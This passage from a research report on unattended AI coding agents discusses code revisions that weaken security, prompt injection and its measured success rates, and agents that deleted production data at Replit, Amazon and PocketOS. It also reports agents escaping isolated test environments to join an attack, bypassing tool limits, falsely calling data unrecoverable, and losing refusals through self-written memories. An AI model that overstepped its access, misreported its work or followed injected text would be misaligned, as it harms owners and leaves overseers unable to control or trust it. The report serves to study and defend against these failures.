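| The model criticises and rewrites its own work | 11.5% | 10.4% |
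| Static analysis must pass | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both must pass | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros in the middle column follow from the design, because a gate that rejects every visible new flaw cannot let the count rise. Chen and colleagues suggest that static analysis made the results in the last column worse because a clean scan led the model to make bolder rewrites. That doesn't easily explain why using both gates together gave the same result as using no safeguard. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per method, so the difference between no safeguard and static analysis is 12 chains against 20, which could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that neither gate reduced the hidden weaknesses.

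SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the researchers' own method, keeps a list of protections that a revision may not remove. One agent finds functions whose names suggest validation or login checks, along with any check between a user's input and a sensitive operation such as a database query, and records each as an "anchor". A second agent writes the revision. A third accepts it only if the tests pass, the analyser finds no new serious flaw, the change is not too large, and the important anchors are still in place. If the revision fails, the second agent gets a report explaining why and tries again. After several failures, the system keeps the old code. A fourth agent turns the failures into written lessons for later rounds. In the shop, the quantity check would probably have become an anchor, and the faster checkout would have had to keep it.

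The drop from 12.5 to 2.1 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the method completed only 77 percent of the requested revisions, and code that changes less has fewer chances to get worse. This can't explain the whole drop, since the gate that combined tests and analysis allowed even less change and did not reduce the hidden weaknesses. However, all the programs were single files of at most 392 lines, and the hidden weaknesses reflect one model's judgement.

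### When revision makes code safer

In Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, repeated revision made code more secure. Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 prompts in eight languages and then revised them three times. The average share of programs with no detected flaw rose from 70.7 to 79.4 percent. Most of the gain came in the first round, and only about 1 to 2 percent of programs went from secure to insecure in later rounds.

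The study calls this self-critique, but before each revision the model received a static analyser's report of the kinds of flaw it had found. The same analyser scored the result, and the study did not test whether the revised programs still worked. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5-Nano criticised its own work without such reports, and the share of chains with more visible flaws stayed at 11.5 percent.

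The starting point matters too. About 30 percent of the programs were insecure before the first revision, whereas Shukla and colleagues started with programs that had no known flaws and could only get worse. The two-state model from earlier shows how one process can produce both results. In the first round, the best of the five models repaired about 8 percent of all programs and spoiled fewer than 1 percent. Since 27 percent were insecure to begin with, that gives a repair rate r of about 0.3 and an error rate q of at most 0.014. If those rates held, the insecure share would settle at about

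q / (q + r) = 0.014 / 0.314 ≈ 4 percent

whether the programs all started out secure or all insecure. (In practice the repair rate fell after the easy flaws were gone, so the share would settle higher.) A loop that clearly improves average code can still make flawless code slightly worse.

The aim of a revision explains only part of the disagreement. In the two revision studies, which used the same starting code for every aim, asking for security instead of features cut the harm by a half to three quarters, but the revisions still made the code less secure. Security improved only when the code had flaws to fix and the model was told about them.

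Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, found a similar mixture when two older models repaired files that configure cloud services. An analyser reported problems after each of up to five rounds, and the best pass rate so far on security checks rose from 73 to 83 percent. But in 13.8 percent of cases, a check that had passed later failed. Most of these cases were ambiguous. For example, one storage area might lose its encryption while another kept it. The figure was 3.3 percent when counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. More than a third of the regressions in the broader count disappeared within a round or two.

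### What newer models do

No published study seems to have followed one program's security through many revisions by models from mid-2026 or later. Recent experiments measure single changes, but one of them is directly relevant to repeated revision.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, and asked agents to write it again. The task was always the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary protection or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time when the similar code was secure, and 42 percent when it was not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35 points. The gap was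 only about 8 points in a second experiment, where the neighbouring code belonged to separate web applications that the agent had no need to read.

When asked to review the insecure code they had just written, three of the models identified the flaw 70 percent of the time on average. But Opus 5.5 warned the user in only 12 percent of such cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap only to 11 to 32 points.

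If an unattended agent drops a security check, later changes may imitate the unprotected version. Sun and colleagues expect this imitation to multiply flaws, though they tested only one step. Imitation can also help, because secure examples made new code more secure.

Agents write insecure new code even without a bad example nearby. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mention security. Five of the six models produced working code on about 90 percent of tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25 percent. The benchmark is weighted towards difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary code is probably much higher. Agents did best at protections that are part of careful programming anyway, such as memory limits. They almost never withheld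 sensitive information when nobody had told them which information was sensitive. An audit of failed runs also found that GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally loosened a strict check as an optimisation, much like the agent in the shop.

Small fixes improve security a great deal. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25 to 46 percent, and raised the scores of two of the other three models by about 16 points. In *PRECEPT* (2026), agents write down general principles from their own security failures. This raised the share of working code that was secure from about 80 percent to between 97 and 98.5 percent on kinds of task the agents had not practised. Those tasks are much easier, since each requires only about ten lines of code by Wu and colleagues' count.

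Another approach is to attack each change before accepting it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that does this and shows the agent any attack that worked. Security improved with every model and harness tested, and the code mostly kept working. Asking an agent to review the change is less dependable. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a GPT model found 8 percentage points fewer of the known flaws with a security harness than in a plain review. Opus 5.5 found 8 points more with a different harness, at about ten times the cost.

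### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Existing code influences agents even though nobody has told them to copy it, and other text can influence them more directly. An agent working on the shop may read customers' bug reports, web pages, documentation for outside components and descriptions of the tools it can use, all of which strangers can write. Prompt injection occurs when the agent wrongly treats text in this material as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker leaves the text where the agent will find it instead of communicating with the agent.

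Older software had a similar problem with databases. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written site would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this solution does not carry over to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. A language model receives the owner's request, the code and the stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can label the web page as data and train the model to give it less authority, but this only gives the model a tendency to ignore instructions in the page, which no mechanism enforces.

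*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". It describes the collapse as the main cause of indirect prompt injection and a contributing cause of tool misuse and of harmful messages spreading between agents.

### Whether anyone expects to eliminate it

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way database attacks can be, and advises developers to limit the damage instead. OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". By July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests and that it had trained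 another model to find new attacks. Anthropic has been more optimistic, describing Claude Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the rates below, which were reported by The Decoder, VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
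|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
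| Claude Opus 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.0% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Newer models do clearly better within a single test, and the coding rates are low. Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. Opus 4.8 has a higher coding rate than the earlier Opus 4.6, probably because its test was harder. A result of zero in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

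Repeated attempts raised attackers' success rate on the graphical interface from 17.8 percent to 78.6 percent, but this took 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, about eight would have been enough. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to attack and others very hard, the same pattern as in agents' ordinary failures, except that an attacker can look for the easy ones. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode found no successful attacks, but a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, reports successes against leading models from every provider.

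Without an enforced boundary, nobody can guarantee that attacks will never succeed. This does not set a minimum success rate, however, and incremental fixes could make a learned tendency to resist attacks extremely reliable. The better argument for a lasting risk is that attackers adapt. When an attack stops working, its author has a reason to try another, whereas a programming task does not get harder because models improve at it. Scale also favours the attacker. If text in a popular package misleads only 0.5 percent of the 10,000 agents that read it, the attack succeeds 50 times.

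### Packages, tools and extensions that change after review

A security review covers what existed on the day it was done. Much of what an agent depends on can change afterwards without any change to the shop's own code. A package is ready-made code that a project downloads, and its publisher can release a new version at any time. Extensions give an agent extra tools, each with a written description of what it does and when to use it. Skills are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and PromptArmor lists them among the entry points for attacks.

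Suppose the owner reviews and approves a delivery-tracking extension in March. In June, somebody takes over the publisher's account and rewrites a tool's description. If the extension loads its descriptions from the publisher's server, the agent reads the new text at its next task, with the permissions the owner granted in March. A malicious package can also do harm when its code runs, even if the model ignores its documentation.

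The owner can restrict the project to reviewed versions of its dependencies. This prevents unnoticed changes but also delays security fixes until the next review, and a fully unattended agent has nobody to do that review. Restricting versions also doesn't protect the agent from bug reports and web pages, which it must read in their current form to be useful. Anthropic notes that for an agent in a browser, every page, embedded document and advertisement is a possible route for an attack. If the agent copies an instruction from a page into its notes, the instruction may also outlast the page.

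David C therefore recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule, taken from an online discussion, is that an agent reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that answers customers' messages could then look up the sender's own order but could not issue credits or see other people's addresses, whatever instructions a message contained.

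The rule is harder to apply to an agent that maintains the shop's code. A stranger who reports a bug has no right to edit the checkout, so an agent that has read the report would lose that right too, even though its job is to fix the bug. The owner can have one agent read the report and pass a second agent only a few fixed facts, such as the page and the error code, but many bugs can't be described that way. For those, either the agent keeps its privileges while it reads a stranger's text, or a person has to review the change.

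## Damage to live systems that cannot be undone

An agent that keeps its privileges while it works can do lasting damage even without an attacker. A mistake in code has no effect until somebody deploys it, but a mistaken command to a live system takes effect at once. Whether the damage is permanent depends on what survives outside the agent's reach. If the agent deletes a database, for example, little data is lost as long as a recent copy is stored elsewhere.

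Most of the published cases follow a similar path. The agent forms a wrong belief about where it is working or what it may do, for example that the database in front of it is a test copy. It holds or finds a credential that permits the action, such as a password or an API token (a string of characters that lets a program give orders to an online service). The command finishes within seconds, before anybody can stop it. The owner then looks for a backup and discovers that there is none, or that the same command deleted it too. The chance of a lasting loss is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

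P(lasting loss) = P(wrong belief) × P(access) × P(nobody stops it) × P(no usable backup)

Suppose an agent forms such a belief in 1 task in 1,000, has dangerous access in half of those cases, and goes unstopped in 90 percent of the cases where it has that access. If 20 percent of owners then have no usable backup, the chance of permanent damage per task is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 9 in 100,000. A better model mainly lowers the first number. The owner can lower the other three with any model, and using credentials that cannot reach live data brings the chance close to zero.

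### Replit: one database for tests and customers

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which banned all changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

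Lemkin had assumed the agent was experimenting on a separate copy of the database, but Replit used a single database for development and for live customers. When some queries returned empty results, the agent ran commands that destroyed data. It later wrote that it had panicked, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

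The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he later learned. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a reply that appears in The Stack that the company had backups and had started to separate development and production databases automatically.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether the shared database caused the data loss. They rebuilt the incident offline as a small project under a code freeze, in which a user asks the agent to repair a broken search. Running the project's tests recreates a table in the production database, which wipes the table's 1,206 records. A control version differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Recent models wiped the records in about half of the runs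 with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about how Lemkin lost his data, because SaaStr mentions destructive commands after empty queries, not a test suite. The agent's harness may also matter. When the researchers ran the same project three times each in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

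### Kiro: the Financial Times and Amazon disagree

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending stopped working in one region for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

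Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

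Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon says it later made peer review mandatory for production access. If Kiro requests approval by default, the engineers had either approved the deletion or configured Kiro not to request approval. Amazon's reply does not address Kiro's reported decision to delete the environment. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, so the comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out an agent's ability to choose that step itself.

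The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon denies that this outage affected AWS. Experiments have not settled the dispute, because Wang and colleagues could not reproduce their cloud version of the Kiro incident. Published reports describe the harmful command but not what led up to it.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account of an incident there on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting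 a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the production database, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

When Jer Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule was about git, the program that records versions of code, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose was clear enough.

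Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered his entire account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. The two statements are partly compatible, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but apparently not what it can do there. A token for PocketOS's live project might therefore still have been able to delete its database.

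They also describe the backups differently. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the command deleted both, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane's post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, therefore describes a loss that turned out to be temporary. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, as Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports. The work took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Crane were in contact. (Leib's article at one point calls Cursor Railway's editor, but they are separate companies.)

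The recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption for Crane's customers. People arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Losses that stayed lost

The best-known cases caused less lasting damage than their headlines suggest. Lemkin and Crane recovered their data, and neither account of the Kiro outage mentions lost data. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live site and a database with years of course material, after a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to mistake real systems for duplicates. Staff at AWS, which hosted his systems, helped him recover the data.

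Others did not get their data back, mostly because the only copy was on the machine where the agent worked. In September 2026, an agent that was rebuilding a test environment mistook links for ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project's version history was also unrecoverable and that the developer had no remote backup. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* describes how Google's Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive, apparently for good.

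Some deletions result from a mistake in a command rather than a wrong belief about the system. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to change the computer's "home folder" setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Most of these users had given the agent full access and turned off its sandbox. Staff at Cursor acknowledged a related fault on Windows, where misplaced quotation marks can make a command meant for one folder apply to the whole drive.

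Backups also cannot undo spending or disclosure. In one case from *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small dataset, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but it could not undo the agents' access to the data.

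### Three collections of incidents

Researchers have started to collect individual cases systematically. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned the labels and a second checked them all. Wang and colleagues built another collection, ROGUE-AI, using AI agents to search for reports and compare each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 of 253 records after this comparison, and in two cases the source contradicted the report. In one of those, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster found that people had done it. ROGUE-AI kept 199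 incidents in which an agent's own action caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* searched complaints that users had filed on the public pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed 16,586 complaints to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them.

| Collection | Entries | What they include | Counts relevant to lasting damage |
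|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Harm, attacks, vulnerabilities and demonstrations, 2022–2026 | 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm |
| ROGUE-AI | 199 | Incidents first reported from January 2025 to October 2026 | 72 with real-world harm, 62 of them without an attacker; 32 involved data loss |
| *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* | 547 | Users' complaints about coding tools | 134 destructive operations; 170 cases of data loss |

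The totals are weaker evidence than they seem. Well over half of the registry's records (285) are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of these did real harm. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, only 38 involve a generative AI system that took the action itself. Most of the others concern physical autonomous machines. Kumar and colleagues had too little information to analyse whether the harm was reversible.

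The researchers rated 326 of the complaints high or critical, but only the critical level means immediate, irreversible harm. The high level covers severe failures that people could repair with a lot of work. Counts from different collections cannot be added together, because the same incident can appear in more than one, as the Replit deletion does.

The collections differ on how much of the actual harm involves attackers. In ROGUE-AI, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products involved an adversary, and most were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having unchecked authority (21). The registry's harmful records are more evenly divided, with 92 attacks seen in the wild and 87 failures without an attacker. The users' complaints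 cover only ordinary use, so they cannot show what share of the harm attackers cause. That share may grow as attackers learn, and successful data theft is easier to overlook than a missing database.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate from them

None of the collections can be used to calculate a failure rate, because none counts how many tasks agents attempted. Successes, such as an agent correctly cleaning up a test database, do not make the news. If people had run a million agent tasks with access to live data, 62 harmful incidents would be a rate of 62 per million, but if they had run a billion, the rate would be a thousand times lower. The number of unreported incidents is just as uncertain.

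ROGUE-AI lists 13 incidents that involved no attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. If people ran more than seven times as many agent tasks, the number of reported incidents per task fell. Better searching or greater media interest could also explain part of the rise.

Reports are selective too. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views, but a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to publish anything. Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that worked are rarely reported. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. In the registry, 54 percent of the records about fully autonomous generative systems involve real harm, compared with 8 percent for assistants. Most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities that researchers found before anyone was harmed, so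 the difference does not show that autonomy makes harm seven times as likely.

The closest thing to a count of attempts is Anthropic's finding that 0.8 percent of sampled agent actions appeared irreversible, but it does not show how many of those actions were mistakes. Wang and colleagues' experiments have a known number of trials, but they recreate situations that had already caused trouble, so they don't give a rate for everyday work either.

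### Whether these are ordinary access-control failures

Amazon's reply about Kiro also applies to other cases. Replit should have kept live data away from an agent that was experimenting, and a token for managing web domains should not be able to delete a database. Carelessly written scripts and tired engineers destroyed data long before language models existed. On this view, the AI is incidental, and the solution is the access controls that good companies already use.

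Wang and colleagues' replications give this argument considerable support. They rebuilt 96 of their incidents in 108 versions, most of them with a matched control that lacked only the hazard that the report had blamed. For each model, they estimated the effect of the hazard as

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Across five models from four companies, harm occurred in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of runs without it. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, an effect of nearly 18 percentage points. Differences between the situations explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2 percent.

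The last comparison understates the role of the model, because the researchers chose varied situations but fairly similar models. When they ran older or weaker models on the replications that had produced no harm, 23 of the replications produced harm without any changes. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12 percent of runs on 63 of the replications, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the original five models. It also avoided a mistake that at least four of the five had made, in which an agent copies placeholders for files stored online, confirms that the copies match and deletes the originals. So better models reduce the chance of a wrong belief.

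Models with identical access also behaved differently once the hazard was visible, which access control alone cannot explain. Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step in 208 runs with small changes, such as adding a warning just before it. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful runs, the model had seen the hazard and none of the changes stopped it. This happened in none of GPT-5.6 Luna's 34 harmful runs.

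Access rules also rest on assumptions about who will use them. An automated deployment program does only what it was written to do, and an engineer with broad permissions usually knows why a command is necessary. Abdelwahab observes that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and that this interpretation can drift. Few engineers who hit a credential error in staging would search unrelated files for another token and use it to delete a volume, as the agent at PocketOS did. The permissions there had been too broad all along, but they caused no damage until the agent used them in a way nobody had foreseen.

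Neither Amazon nor Wang and colleagues compared agents with people who had the same access and tasks. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but without such a comparison this does not establish that they are equally common. Human and AI errors can also be hard to separate. In a later statement about outages of its retail site, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

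Either narrower access or a better decision by the agent would have prevented the damage in the Replit and PocketOS cases, and in Kiro's if the Financial Times is right. Whoever is to blame, access is easier to fix, because an owner can narrow it today but cannot make an agent's decisions reliable.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

| Safeguard | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Cost in autonomy |
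|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Yes, if the agent could not delete live data | Yes, if it could not delete the environment | Yes, with a token that could only change domains | The agent cannot do legitimate work that involves deletion |
| Separate credentials for the agent | Yes | Yes | Only if the domain token was out of its reach | Somebody or something else must make changes to live systems |
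| Protected backups | No, but they made the loss temporary | No, though they might have shortened the outage | No, but they saved the data | Almost none |
| Confirmation before deletion | Yes, if the system enforced it | Probably, with a second reviewer | Probably, if the host required it | The agent waits for a person |

Narrow permissions work only if somebody can list in advance what the agent will need, and if they cover every route the agent could take. Railway's dashboard, for example, delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that carried them out at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, harm occurred in 2 to 5 percent of runs with limits on the agent's tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps. The share rose to between 10 and 43 percent when the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the limits.

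Limits work better when they check exactly what they are meant to protect. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it, like the delivery-tracking extension described earlier. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint that changes whenever the text of the tool's description does.

Telling an agent not to do something is a poor substitute for denying it the permission to do it. An assistant called OpenClaw was told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 39 of 50 agents that could not finish their task asked for help on a shared message board, although their instructions forbade it.

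With separate credentials, an agent has its own account instead of using its user's. Australia's government began investigating an OpenAI agent in September 2026 because it had entered official health portals. In a replication, five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. Without the user's saved sign-ins, an agent would have to ask for access. But an agent without access to live systems also cannot deploy its own changes, so this safeguard rules out the most autonomous arrangement unless an automatic release system deploys them.

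Of the four, protected backups reduce the agent's autonomy least. They have to be recent, and the agent's credentials must not allow it to delete them. Railway now also applies its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, including deletions of backups. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but an unattended system could easily run through a weekend before a person looked at it. Backups and delays count as incremental fixes because they let the agent work without human checks. They reduce lasting data loss more dependably than any of the model changes described here.

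Confirmation had the best record in the replications, with no harm in 27 runs for each of the five models. But the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for, whereas real users of Claude Code approved nearly all the prompts they saw. GPT-5.6 Luna also completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26 percent) with confirmation, compared with 40 percent without any safeguard, though the two groups of tasks were not identical.

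The content of the prompt probably matters a great deal. Crane would have learned very little from a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and numbers. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 runs. When the warning named only the hazard, the model did harm in 58 percent of runs. People may also benefit from being told the consequence, but someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning.

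Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agent actions look irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would reach about eight of them. If each needs approval, the agent must either wait until morning or leave those steps undone. That would probably be acceptable for a shop but might not be for a business that wants its agent to repair outages at night.

All four safeguards are weakest when the harmful action is the one the agent is supposed to take. To issue the shop's credits, the agent needed permission to change customers' balances, and the owner, if asked to confirm, would have seen a request for the credits they had ordered. A monthly cap of €500 would have limited the loss, but it would also have blocked correct credits above that amount.

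## When the agent itself changes during use

Spending caps, permissions and test results are all based on the agent as it was when the owner set it up, but the agent may change. Suppose the shop's agent also handles complaints and keeps notes on which replies earned good ratings. In January it turns down a refund on worn shoes, as the owner's test requires. By June its notes link refunds with five-star ratings, and it offers refunds to customers who never asked. The owner has changed nothing and still has the January test result on file, but the agent might no longer pass that test.

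*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes "misevolution", in which an agent improves itself by some measure but picks up harmful behaviour in the process. The paper covers four ways an agent can change, and replacement by the supplier is a fifth.

| What changes | What drives the change | Why an earlier test may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that training sets | Scores on practice tasks, some of which the model invents | Training can alter behaviour on requests that the practice tasks never covered |
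| Memory | Results and ratings of past tasks | The test ran without the notes the agent now reads |
| Tools and skills | A need that arises during a task | The agent reuses something that did not exist at the time of the test |
| Workflow or instructions | Scores of rival versions, or the agent's review of its own record | The same model now follows different steps or rules |
| The supplier's model | The supplier's own tests and plans | The owner tested a different model |

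In products, agents most often change their own memory and skills. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 research methods, also examined 14 products. Thirteen keep memory, skills or similar material between sessions, and three allow lasting changes to the harness. There is no documentation of any of them retraining its model on a user's own repository, which would take a lot of work to check and be hard to reverse.

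### Four kinds of misevolution

Shao and colleagues ran separate experiments on the first four rows of the table. To test changes to weights, they compared open models before and after self-training, including a method in which a model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. All the models became less safe on standard tests, even when the invented tasks contained nothing harmful. One agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one small model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to only 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training.

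In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real bug reports for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Researchers then asked it for malicious code. With the same weights, it refused 99.4 percent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them.

In a second memory experiment, which resembles the shop's refunds, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an action had worked well in the past but was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent suggests deep breathing to a user who has been shot. The seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made unsafe choices in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and in none without the memories. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the figure measures how easily such memories sway a model, not how often agents write them.

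They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an older Qwen model. Its behaviour was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which its safety collapsed. Each check used only ten test queries, but the result suggests that a single event can make an agent unsafe even if it recently passed a check.

An automatic search revised an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to find the steps that scored best on short programming problems. The best-scoring version generated three answers and combined them in a final step. That step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request might also be the most harmful.

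| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a caution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The cautions were instructions to the agent to treat memories as references only, or to consider safety in the final step. They were easy to add and helped, but none restored the original behaviour.

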